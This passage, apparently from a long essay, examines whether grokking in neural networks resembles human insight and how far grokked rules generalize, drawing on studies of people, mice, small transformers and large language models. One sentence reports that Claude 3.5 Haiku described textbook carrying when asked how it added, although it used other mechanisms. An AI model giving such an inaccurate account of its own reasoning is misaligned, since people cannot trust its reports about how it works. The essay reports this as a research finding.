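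The length of the delay is also a poor guide to the difficulty of the rule. Miller and colleagues added 10 to 40 random, irrelevant digits to arithmetic problems modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added digits, even though the rule stayed the same.

### Reading a late jump

We can't infer from a late jump in test accuracy alone that the learner has adopted a new method, because the linear student shows such a jump without ever doing so. We also can't infer that anything inside the learner changed abruptly. Plotting test loss as well helps to detect a threshold effect, but test loss can stay flat while features form steadily, as in the recursive feature machine, or while weights mainly shrink, as in the magnet task. Prompt generalization, in turn, is no reason to think that a network lacks a general algorithm.

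Conclusions drawn from a network's internals are much safer. Nanda and colleagues' case for Fourier multiplication rests on the finished network, so it would be just as strong if training and test accuracy had risen together. Their claim that the algorithm was forming before the jump also holds, because it rests on restricted and excluded loss. But a similar accuracy curve is not enough to extend either conclusion to another network.

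The same distinction applies to the subtitle of Levi and colleagues' paper, "A Solvable Model that Groks without Understanding". They show that the student doesn't pass from memorization to understanding when its test accuracy jumps. That leaves open whether the finished student understands. With enough training examples, its weights converge on the teacher's, and it gives the right answer for any input, including numbers far larger than those in its training set.

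## How grokking compares with human insight

Quite different processes can produce a late jump in test accuracy, so similar learning curves are weak evidence that networks and people change in the same way. A better test is to give both the same task and look at what happens inside the network. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) came closest to doing this. It compared 99 people with 99 small networks on a task in which an unannounced shortcut became available partway through.

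### A shortcut in the colour of the dots

On each trial, a person saw a cloud of moving dots, either orange or purple, and pressed one of two keys. The correct key depended on which way the dots moved. People had to learn this from feedback, without being told which features mattered. On the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people got about 60% of answers right, where guessing would give 50%. For the first 400 trials the colour was random. After that, orange always went with the left key and purple with the right, so anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and get even the hardest trials right.

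Löwe and colleagues looked for three signs of insight: suddenness, selectivity (only some people make the switch) and a delay that varies from person to person. To measure suddenness, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as abrupt if the curve was steeper than that of anyone in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this test, 49 of the 99 switched abruptly, after an average of 130 trials. The change often took only a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds. In a questionnaire afterwards, 57 people said that they had used colour, but these were not all the same people:

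| | Said they had used colour | Did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched abruptly** | 39 | 10 |
| **Did not switch abruptly** | 18 | 32 |

The 18 people in the lower left presumably learned to use colour too gradually to pass the test. Of the ten in the upper right, some may have switched without being aware of it. Others may have had steep curves by chance, because even among people who never used colour, about one in 21 would exceed the steepest of 20 controls.

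The networks received two numbers on each trial, one for motion and one for colour. Löwe and colleagues matched each network to one person, adjusting the motion signal so that the two were equally accurate before colour became useful. Then 46 of the 99 networks switched abruptly, after an average of 175 trials. In a version with an extra layer of 48 units, 18 of 99 did. Networks matched to people who switched were no more likely to switch than the others, so differences in earlier accuracy or trial order don't explain which ones switched.

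### Preparation behind a closed gate

Each network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight *w* and by a second adjustable number *g*, called a gate. With *m* standing for motion and *c* for colour, the output is

$$g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \text{noise},$$

and its sign determines the answer. Training reduces the squared error plus a penalty of 0.07 × (|*g*<sub>m</sub>| + |*g*<sub>c</sub>|). While colour is random, this penalty holds the colour gate close to zero. The weights carry no penalty, and Löwe and colleagues added a little random noise to every update, so the colour weight could drift a long way from zero with almost no effect on the network's answers.

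When colour becomes useful, the size of that weight largely determines whether the gate opens. If the weight and the gate are both positive, the equations imply that the error pushes the gate further open on trials where

$$0.22 \times w_c \times \text{shortfall} > 0.07.$$

Here 0.22 is the strength of the colour signal, and the shortfall is the distance between the output and its target. When colour became useful, Löwe and colleagues found an average colour weight of 1.2 in the networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the others. A shortfall of 0.27 is enough to open the gate further when the weight is 1.2, but the shortfall must reach 0.80 when the weight is 0.4, which requires a trial where the motion signal helps very little. Once the gate starts to open, the weight also changes faster, and this speeds up the gate's opening.

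To test whether the colour weights matter, Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the average weights of those that had switched, and the share of abrupt switches rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. They say the colour weights hold "silent knowledge", but the term is misleading because colour hadn't predicted anything yet. Over the 800 trials before colour became useful, noise of the strength they used would by itself move a weight about 1.1 from its starting value on average. The networks that later switched did learn silently after colour became useful. In the first five trials after the change, the signal pushing on the colour gate was about five times as strong in these networks as in the others, although their answers were still the same as before.

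The number of networks that switch depends on the settings. None switched abruptly without noise in the updates, and all did with somewhat more noise than usual. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. The close match between 46 networks and 49 people is therefore not strong evidence that people and networks switch for the same reason.

### Why the dot task is not grokking

The networks in this experiment switched strategies rather than generalizing after memorizing. There was no held-out test set, and their first strategy, judging by motion, was a correct rule that stayed correct. The task also changed, because colour only later began to predict the answer, whereas a grokking network trains on the same examples throughout.

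The penalty plays almost opposite roles in the two cases. In grokking, weight decay usually helps the general solution arrive sooner. It penalizes the square of each weight, so its pull weakens as a weight approaches zero. The penalty on the gates pulls equally hard on small and large gates, so the colour signal has to overcome a threshold. When Löwe and colleagues tried a squared penalty, accuracy still rose abruptly, but the networks no longer differed much in whether or when they switched. Their networks' resemblance to people therefore depends on the constant pull, which ordinary weight decay lacks.

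The experiment mainly supports a conclusion about people. Psychologists have proposed that insight depends on a special process, separate from gradual learning. If a network with four adjustable numbers and an ordinary learning rule can produce a sudden, selective and delayed switch, that pattern alone is not evidence that people have a special process. Löwe and colleagues don't claim that their networks had insights in the full sense. In the preprint, they say that present-day machines lack awareness of their own thinking and so can't have aha moments.

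### Practice after mastery in mice

These networks keep learning while their performance stays the same, which raises the question of whether brains do too. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues looked for this in *Do Mice Grok?* (2024), using recordings that Berners-Lee and colleagues had published in 2023. (Tanishq Kumar, the first author, also led the paper that explains grokking as a late start to feature learning.) Four mice learned to tell a target smell, a mixture of three components, from hundreds of others that contained none of the three. They licked to one side for the target and to the other for anything else. They mastered the task in eight days. The experimenters then trained them for another 18 days and recorded from about 15 to 20 neurons a day in the posterior piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells.

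The mice's choices hardly changed during those 18 days, but the activity of their neurons did. A simple classifier became better at detecting from this activity whether a mouse was smelling the target. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most difficult trials, measured as the closest 1% and the closest 5% to the classifier's dividing line, became substantially more distant from it. The cortex therefore continued to separate the smells more clearly long after the mice could tell them apart.

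After the 18 days, the mice smelled new mixtures that shared one component with the target, which made them harder to reject. Mice with more overtraining tended to do better on these. But nobody had tested the mice on the new mixtures earlier, so there is no test curve to show whether the ability developed gradually, suddenly or before overtraining began. The late, abrupt rise in test accuracy that Kumar and colleagues report comes from a simulated network trained on artificial smells. The mice's test mixtures were also of a harder kind than their training mixtures, whereas the test cells in modular addition are a random part of the same table.

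The change in the neurons is uncertain too. Kumar and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that others had designed for a different question. Each day's recording covered a different sample of neurons, so the data can't show how any one neuron changed. One mouse's neural responses to the target and to other smells were slightly less distinct at the end of overtraining than at the start. They excluded the last few days for another mouse, when the classifier did far worse than chance although the mouse still performed well. The mice also still made occasional mistakes, and learning from these might explain the change. Kumar and colleagues describe the findings as suggestive.

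Kumar and colleagues also propose an explanation for a long-standing puzzle about animal learning. In some experiments, when the right and wrong responses are swapped, animals that have practised a task well past mastery adapt faster than those that stopped at mastery. The extra practice may improve the animals' learned features, so that after the swap they need to relearn only how to respond. However, the simulation meant to illustrate this compared a trained network with an untrained one. A direct test would compare an overtrained network with one whose training stopped at mastery.

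If the result in mice holds up, it resembles the violinist's 10,000 hours of practice more than insight, since nothing suggests that a mouse suddenly saw the task differently. It still matters for the comparison because an animal's representation of a task may also keep improving while its performance stays flat, which would make hidden progress seem less peculiar to artificial networks.

### What solvers can tell about their own progress

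If human insight arrived without hidden progress, the hidden progress in grokking would count against calling it an insight. The best-known evidence that human insight might arrive this way comes from Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. They gave students textbook algebra problems and short puzzles that seem to need a single key idea. One puzzle asks when water lilies that double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days will cover half of it (the answer is day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked how close they felt to the solution on a line from "cold" to "hot".

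Warmth tended to rise steadily on algebra problems but mostly stayed low on puzzles until the answer came. This was only a tendency, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between type of problem and rise in warmth. When the same student solved an algebra problem and a puzzle, warmth rose more on the algebra problem about two times out of three, leaving ties aside. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale in 78% of correct solutions to puzzles and anagrams. It rose more steadily before wrong answers.

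The students were also poor at predicting which puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five puzzles and five algebra problems by how likely they thought they were to solve each. Their rankings correlated at 0.40 with their results on the algebra problems but only at 0.08 with their results on the puzzles. The group's success rates predicted an individual's results on the puzzles much better, with a correlation of 0.77.

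Later results on warmth are mixed. In *Novel Approaches for Studying Creativity in Creative Cognition, Artistic Performance*, a collection edited by Fine, Danek and colleagues (2020), Kizilirmak and colleagues report that warmth rose more abruptly for riddles people solved with an aha experience than for those they solved without one. But in another experiment, people said directly whether they had solved each problem by insight, and their warmth ratings did not differ between insight and non-insight solutions.

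A warmth rating measures how close a person feels to a solution, and people might make progress that they can't feel. Even the clearest warmth results, in which ratings stay flat and then jump, are therefore what one would expect whether the solution formed suddenly or formed gradually without the person's awareness.

### Discoveries that come before awareness

Some experiments suggest that people make this kind of unfelt progress. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) cite experiments by Bowers and colleagues (1990) as evidence that insight involves processes people can't report. In one task, people saw two sets of three words. The words in one set were all associated with a fourth word, while those in the other had nothing in common. People who couldn't find the connecting word still did better than chance at guessing which set had one.

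Children can use a discovery before they can report it. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can calculate the answer or see that adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing. The researchers timed each answer and asked the children how they had solved the problem. A child who answers too quickly to have done the sum has probably used the shortcut, even if she says she calculated.

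Judging by their solution times, almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. When every problem allowed the shortcut, Siegler and Stern found that 80% of the children reported it within five trials of first using it. A lack of vocabulary apparently didn't cause the delay, since the children described the shortcut soon afterwards.

These findings show that human insight can have hidden antecedents, so the gradual formation of the circuit for modular addition doesn't by itself rule out insight. But the children were using the shortcut before they reported it, whereas the network's circuit was forming while its answers to unseen problems were still wrong. The colour weights in Löwe and colleagues' networks are a closer parallel to the circuit, since they too developed before any visible change in behaviour. Hunches fall between these cases, because people could use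 some information about the solution but couldn't yet give it.

None of the human evidence shows a long, steady build-up like the one in modular addition. The experiments show that a child can discover the shortcut some trials before she becomes aware of it, but they don't show how quickly the discovery happens, and it may be abrupt.

### Waiting without being stuck

The plateau in grokking differs from an impasse, the stage at which a solver has run out of ideas, though the two are often compared. A network on the plateau already gets its training examples right, while someone stuck on the chessboard puzzle is still failing at the problem she is working on.

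People in the dot experiment weren't stuck either, since they could use motion to answer correctly on most trials. Löwe and colleagues treat the delay before people discover a better method as analogous to an impasse, because during that time people don't know that one exists. Grokking is more like this sort of discovery, in which someone who is already doing well enough finds a better method.

In another respect, grokking is closer to the chessboard puzzle than to the dot experiment, because neither the solver nor the network receives new information during the wait. People in the dot experiment couldn't have found the shortcut at the start, because it didn't exist yet.

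People also sometimes solve a problem after putting it aside. *Insight under the learning lens* (Löwe, 2024) describes experiments in which people who reached N2 sleep during a daytime nap were more likely to discover a hidden rule afterwards. The dissertation relates this to a theory that deeper sleep weakens connections between neurons, much as a regularization penalty shrinks a network's weights. Results from the networks offer mixed support at best for this link, because a stronger penalty made their switches rarer. Grokking doesn't involve putting the problem aside, since the plateau consists of thousands of training steps and the network stays as it is if training stops.

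### One puzzle or thousands of exercises

A person usually has an insight while thinking about one problem. A grokking network computes each answer in a single pass, and grokking changes the weights it uses for every problem. On this view, the human parallel is learning a skill over many exercises, and the plateau is a period of practice.

One can also treat the whole table as a single problem. Power and colleagues compared filling it in to solving a Sudoku, where the printed digits are clues to one puzzle. On this view, the training examples are the clues, the blank cells are the solution, and the training run is one attempt. Grokking then looks much more like insight, because the rule that fills one blank also fills the others.

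I find no strong reason in the experiments to prefer one description over the other.

Even on the second description, the attempt involves more repetition than any human attempt. In Nanda and colleagues' run on addition modulo 113, the network had trained on each of its roughly 3,800 examples about 10,000 times by the time test accuracy rose. The people in the dot experiment who switched abruptly did so an average of 130 trials after the shortcut appeared.

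### A new representation, slowly built

Gestalt psychologists explained insight as restructuring, a change in how the solver represents the problem. Restructuring is hard to study in people because researchers usually have to infer the new representation from the solution it is supposed to explain.

The best case for likening grokking to insight is the change in representation, which researchers can examine directly in networks. A network that learns modular addition comes to place the numbers on circles, and this new representation lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Löwe and colleagues' networks, by contrast, receive motion and colour as separate inputs from the start and only change how much each one counts. The linear student in Levi and colleagues' work likewise keeps the same features throughout.

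Insight is a sudden change of representation, but when a network learns modular addition, most of the change in its representation is gradual. Lin and Wang's checkerboard task is a better candidate for insight, because the representation there seems to have changed nearly as abruptly as the score. However, they had selected runs in which the score rose quickly, and something relevant had changed in the network long before the rise.

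### How sudden the jump is

Training steps can't be converted into seconds, but the length of a change can be compared with the length of the wait before it. In the dot experiment, people who switched abruptly waited an average of 130 trials, and the switch often took a few trials. In Power and colleagues' division run, the climb in test accuracy lasted up to nine times as long as the wait. The climb was also longer than the wait in Bertolotti and Cazzola's milder example, so neither climb is sudden by the standard of the dot experiment.

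Other runs have much steeper climbs, and the recursive feature machine went from failure to success within a few rounds. So grokking is sudden in some cases but not all. Even a steep rise may come from a threshold in how accuracy is measured rather than a sudden change in the learner. Human accuracy on yes-or-no answers could hide gradual learning in the same way, which is one reason Löwe and colleagues compared people's curves with a control group's instead of relying on a fixed score.

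Whether all networks succeed or only some also varies from case to case. Only some of Ootani's small transformers succeeded, whereas all ten of Truong and colleagues' runs on modular addition generalized, differing only in when. Random variation determines which networks succeed when the settings make success borderline. Noise had a similar role in the dot networks, but nobody has shown that it explains why some people notice the colour and others don't.

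### Behaviour, process and experience

Whether grokking counts as insight depends on how one defines insight, and the studies of people use different definitions. Löwe and colleagues define it by behaviour, the Gestalt tradition by restructuring, and Metcalfe and Wiebe by experience. The first two definitions divide the artificial learners as follows:

| Learner | Abrupt improvement after a delay | New representation |
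|---|---|---|
| Löwe and colleagues' networks | In about half | No, only a new weighting of two given inputs |
| Transformers on modular addition | Always late in grokking, but not always abrupt | Yes, mostly built before the jump |
| Lin and Wang's networks on the checkerboard | Yes, in the selected runs | Yes, mostly visible only around the jump |
| Levi and colleagues' linear student | Late, and sometimes fairly abrupt | No |

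A behavioural definition of insight admits some cases of grokking, but it is so permissive that it also admits a linear student whose errors merely shrink until they fall below a tolerance. Someone who thinks insight involves seeing a problem differently will reject that example and treat the behavioural signs as, at most, a reason to examine the learner's internal workings.

A definition based on restructuring excludes the linear student and Löwe and colleagues' networks, and makes modular addition a partial match, because the network reaches the solution by forming a new representation, but does so gradually. One could reply that nobody has shown human restructuring to be sudden either. Warmth ratings show that the solution often feels sudden, and Siegler and Stern's results show that awareness can arrive after the discovery. If human insight also turned out to rest on a representation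 that forms gradually, excluding modular addition for being gradual would be inconsistent. This part of the comparison is unresolved mainly because we know much less about how the representation forms in people than in the network.

Metcalfe and Wiebe define insight problems by the solver's experience. A problem is an insight problem for a particular person if her warmth, her own estimate of how close she is to a solution, stays low and then jumps when she finds the answer. Grokking doesn't meet this definition, because the networks in these experiments output answers to arithmetic problems and don't rate how close they are to a solution. Test accuracy can't replace these ratings, because it is the researchers' measure of the network's performance, not the network's own estimate of its progress. Even a network trained to report its progress would show only that it could estimate that progress,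 which it might do without any feeling.

The definitions can also conflict when applied to people. In the dot experiment, ten participants switched abruptly but didn't say they had used colour. They had an insight by the behavioural test, unless their steep curves were due to chance. But if they answered the questionnaire accurately, they didn't have one under a definition that requires awareness of the discovery.

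## How far the learned rule carries beyond its training task

A network that has grokked modular addition gives the right answer for pairs of numbers it never trained on, but those pairs come from the same table and use the same symbols as the training pairs. A harder test would change the modulus or the notation. Another would require a network that has learned many separate facts to combine some it has never seen together.

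### New pairs from the same table

The standard experiments test only new pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues' network takes two numbers as input but not the modulus, so a user can't specify addition modulo 59 instead of 113. The network can't handle new notation either, because its algorithm begins by looking up each symbol's place on the circles, and an unfamiliar symbol has only a random place. Giving that symbol the coordinates of the number it stands for should be enough, since the later steps use only the coordinates. But the network would have to learn those coordinates from examples, whereas a pupil can be told that X now means 7.

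Ootani's experiments with missing rows come closer to such a test. He removed whole rows from an addition table modulo 10, so that some digits never appeared in training as one of the two numbers but still appeared as the other. Someone who knows that 7 + 4 equals 4 + 7 could fill in much of a missing row from the matching column. Ootani calculated a ceiling for these tables (about 14% with three rows missing) by treating the missing rows as impossible to recover, which is true only for a learner that doesn't assume order is irrelevant. Even networks with 50 million weights didn't exceed this ceiling, so they apparently didn't learn from the rest of the table that order is irrelevant, at least not in a form they could apply to a new row.

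He also varied the notation, making some digits stand for different numbers in the two positions. In ordinary notation, networks of every size learned the table. With five digits reassigned, 7 of 12 networks of the smallest size learned it, compared with 2 of 12 with a million weights and none of 12 with 50 million. A change of notation can therefore determine whether a network learns the rule at all. This isn't evidence about transfer, because each network trained from scratch on its own notation.

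### Facts the network has never combined

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains the most informative test of new combinations. It tests whether a transformer can chain two facts in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate step. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964".

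They invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 randomly chosen relations to others, which made 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer of the same design as GPT-2 on all of these facts, plus a random sample of the two-step facts that follow from 95% of them. The network was therefore trained to combine most of the single facts, but the remaining 2,000 appeared in training only on their own.

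The network can be tested on two kinds of unseen two-step facts. The first kind is built from the 95% of facts it has practised combining, so the test is much like filling in blank cells in a table. The second kind is built from the other 5%, which the network knows individually but has never combined with anything.

The network grokked on facts it had practised combining. It fitted the training set by about step 14,000, when its accuracy on unseen combinations of these facts was at most 9.2%, and that accuracy came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on facts it had never combined was zero, and remained zero when Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps.

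In a second task, the network again generalized late, but this time it also succeeded on facts held out of all the training comparisons. The task used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, each with one of 20 values. The network had to identify which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, or whether they were equal. Wang and colleagues again held out some facts (10%).

### Why comparison works and composition doesn't

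To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues examined the network's intermediate states at each layer. They translated these states into the symbols they most resembled, and swapped in states from a run with a slightly different input to see whether the answer changed.

In the composition task, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact, her year of birth. Information only moves upwards through a transformer, so once the network has found Michelle, it can't go back to the facts stored in its lower layers. It needs a second copy of them in the upper layers. Training favors storing a fact there only if that fact has served as the second step of some training example. The 2,000 held-out facts had never been used that way, so although the network found the right linking entity for them, it failed at the second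 lookup.

A comparison doesn't have this problem because neither fact depends on the other. The network looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. In another experiment on composition, Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The network then learned to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than the practised ones.

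The network builds the second copy during the delay. The linking entity was readable in the middle layers from the start of the plateau, but its influence on the answer was very weak at first and grew as test accuracy rose. Before that, the network had probably memorized most of the two-step facts outright.

These circuits fit the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. With 7.2 two-step training facts for every practised single fact, memorizing everything would require storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-layered lookup needs at most 80,000, two copies of each single fact. When Wang and colleagues increased the ratio of two-step to single facts, the network generalized sooner, and at a ratio of 18 it reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set. Increasing the number of facts at a fixed ratio had no such effect. They conclude that the distribution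 of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two findings are compatible. In modular addition, a network must store more to memorize extra examples but no more to generalize, whereas in a larger world of facts both requirements grow together, so their ratio stays the same.

The comparison circuit can also handle a harder version of the task, in which the network never received the attribute values of the held-out entities, only some comparisons between them and other entities. It correctly compared two held-out entities with each other 99.3% of the time. It had worked out most of the missing values, although it was never trained to output them. Wang and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did little better than guessing at best. The test conditions were unequal, however, because the small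 network had trained at length on these facts, while the two commercial models had to find them in a long prompt.

### Real facts and new facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried the same approach on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Real collections of facts contain too few two-step examples. Their dataset had about one for every two single facts, and a network trained on this data alone showed no late improvement. They therefore used a language model to generate many more examples. For comparison questions, 120 single facts and 60 two-step examples became 1,000 and 8,000, so most of the training data was synthetic.

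The abstract of Abramov and colleagues' paper reports an accuracy of "up to 95-100%". That holds for comparisons, which are mostly yes-or-no questions such as whether two places are in the same country. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 59% to 96% for comparisons and from 3% to 7% for composition. These figures come from the best of three runs and from facts reduced to short triplets. With facts in full paragraphs, the gains on new combinations were modest. Wang and colleagues had found the same split between comparison and composition in an invented world.

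Even a network that can combine held-out facts may not be able to use facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers whose layers share weights on a world like Wang and colleagues', then taught them 2,000 new single facts. Suppose one new fact is that Barack's tutor is Ana, and the network already knows where Ana was born. It can usually answer at once where Barack's tutor was born. But if the new fact is Ana's birthplace, the network correctly identifies Ana as the tutor but fails to answer where she was born. Sharing weights should have made one stored copy of the fact available to both steps, but that is evidently not enough. A person who learns where Ana was born can use the fact in this way without further practice.

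He, Zhang and colleagues also found that the circuit and the delay can occur separately. When they added training examples that used each held-out fact in the reasoning step where the test would need it, the network learned within 300,000 training steps what had otherwise taken about a million. It produced the linking entity in its middle layers just as the slower network did, and handled new facts equally well. When the extra examples covered only the second reasoning step, test accuracy still rose late, but the linking entity no longer appeared in the middle layers. This network memorized new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Its learning curve looked like grokking, but it had learned something narrower. The experiments cover only transformers with shared weights, and the presence of a readable linking entity is fairly coarse evidence that two networks work the same way.

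### When the rule doesn't last

A network can also lose what it has learned on the original task. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated two well-known experiments, one on handwritten digits and one on modular addition, and kept training far beyond the usual stopping point. In both, test accuracy rose late and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In the digits network, which had no weight decay, test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million. Their abstract describes this as a fall "to chance", but chance for ten digits would be 10%. They call the collapse anti-grokking, and it differs from ungrokking because the training set doesn't shrink.

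Prakash and Martin link the collapse to many "correlation traps". To find these, they shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which should leave only random noise, and look for eigenvalues (measures of the matrix's strength in particular directions) that are far too large for noise. Some traps in the digits network seem to correspond to single memorized examples. Adding weight decay made that network's collapse milder. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same sequence in a GPT-2 model set up to grok.

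Such a collapse is not inevitable. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), 16 of 20 transformers trained on modular arithmetic with weight decay kept their accuracy for 20,000 epochs. All five with the weakest weight decay kept it, but one or two of the five at each stronger setting lost it, so the outcome depended partly on the random seed. Continued training can therefore replace a general solution with a less general one that fits the training examples equally well.

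### Looking for grokking when the data go by once

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They usually see each document only once or a few times, and the data is not a table with some cells held out for testing. Anyone looking for grokking in pretraining therefore first has to decide what counts as memorizing and what counts as an unseen example.

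Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of factual question. Different groups of texts reached low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved some time later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no single moment at which the whole model generalized.

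Li and colleagues define memorizing much more loosely than is usual for arithmetic tables. They note that the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen that text, which is already a kind of generalization. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's score was bound to rise at about that point. The evidence for a delay depends on how they matched these groups with training texts by similarity of content.

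Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out set. Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute from grammar tests, in which the model has to give a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", a higher probability than an incorrect one with "this sketches". They counted a test as exposed if either key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

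In a model with 60 million weights, accuracy reached 80% on exposed tests 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed tests, for five kinds of grammatical rule. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce these lags. However, the five rules were selected from 67 over several rounds, and the last round removed a rule that showed no lag. The unexposed tests may also be harder just because phrases that never occur in the training text tend to contain rarer words, and comparing with random splits can't rule this out.

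The largest of these lags is under a thousand steps, and Muckatira and colleagues therefore call their result an analogue of grokking. Even when a phrase was new to the model, it had been trained on many other sentences that follow the same rule. Both studies give some evidence that language models succeed on familiar material before related new material, but neither shows a model that finishes memorizing a task and then, on the same data, replaces its stored answers with a rule.

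### How a large model adds 36 and 59

Large language models do learn to add ordinary numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found several mechanisms working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near the estimate that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of these mechanisms.

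The large model's last-digit mechanism does addition modulo 10, the task that small networks grok. It works by looking up a stored pair. The model combines this lookup with an estimate to solve sums it has never seen, so a small stored table can be part of a general method. The lookup also became active in other contexts, such as journal citations in which the year follows from the volume number. Researchers can't observe this kind of reuse in small networks trained on a single table.

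Other models show a mechanism closer to the clock algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines three models with six to eight billion weights. They represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. The paper proposes that the models add by combining these positions much as the clock algorithm does. The straight line is needed because ordinary sums, unlike clock hours, don't wrap round. Both studies examined finished models, so they don't show whether the mechanisms appeared after a delay.

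### From small networks to large ones

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that a large model uses many kinds of mechanism side by side, from verbatim recall to compact circuits, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task. The sum 36 + 59 supports this, since a model uses both an estimate and a stored table to reach the answer. A verdict on the network that adds modulo 113 applies only to one circuit in a network trained for a single task. That network shows that training can produce such a circuit, but establishing whether a large model relies on something similar for a particular task requires tracing how the model performs that task.

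Limits that come from a network's design may carry over to large language models better than the algorithm it learns. The failure on composition arises because ordinary transformers don't share facts between their lower and upper layers, and Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger versions of their network. Large language models mostly have the same kind of layers. But their training text may use the same fact in many different combinations, which would give them the second copy of the fact, in the upper layers, that the small network lacked. They can also write down an intermediate result and read it back. The experiment therefore predicts difficulty only where a large model has to chain two facts without writing down the intermediate result, and where its training text rarely used the second fact that way.

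## The case that a grokked network understands

The best-known argument that whether a network understands depends partly on how it reaches its answers comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its memory contains every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks all sound sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the reply that comes next. It would talk like an ordinary person, but Block denied that it was intelligent, because it only searches a list. He concluded that two systems could respond alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

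### A lookup table small enough to build

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would be far too long, but the equivalent for modular addition is easy to make. A complete table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each (the base-2 logarithm of 113), which comes to about 11 kilobytes. A grokked network that gets every pair right gives exactly the same answers as the table, but the table retrieves them, while the network places numbers on circles and combines their angles. Anyone who thinks that the network might understand modular addition and the table certainly doesn't has accepted Block's point.

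In grokking, a single network also answers in both ways at different times. Early in the plateau, Nanda and colleagues' network got its roughly 3,800 training pairs right much as a table would, and by the end it computed the answers. A test on only the training pairs would not have distinguished the two stages. But Block's argument requires systems that behave alike in every situation, and the early network failed on the rest of the table. It also wasn't literally a table, since its memorized answers were spread over shared weights and the circuit soon began to form alongside them. A strict comparison has to be between the finished network and the complete table.

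Ben-Yami (2005) objects, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine gives only the answers that its programmers supplied in advance, like a suitor reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The grokked network differs from a table on this view too, because nobody supplied its answers to the held-out pairs. One can therefore distinguish the network from a table without settling whether inner processing matters in itself.

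### Replacing facts with a principle

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that understanding consists of seeing connections. They say a system has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things to one another as facts, or keeps track of a changing situation. Their example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello that learned to keep an internal record of the board. The highest kind, principled understanding, requires a grasp of the rule that unifies many facts. A neural network reaches this kind when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that generates them.

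A general procedure is not enough for this. Many language models contain a circuit called an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit will complete a later "Michael" with "Jordan". It works equally well on random symbols. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't capture a principle that connects a body of facts. The modular-addition circuit does, and they say that it "functionally satisfies" the main conditions for explanatory understanding in recent philosophy:

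| Condition | What meets it, according to Beckmann and Queloz |
|---|---|
| Explanatory connections | The circuit embodies a network of them |
| Factivity (the connections must really hold) | The trigonometric identities are true |
| Unification | One principle covers all the sums |
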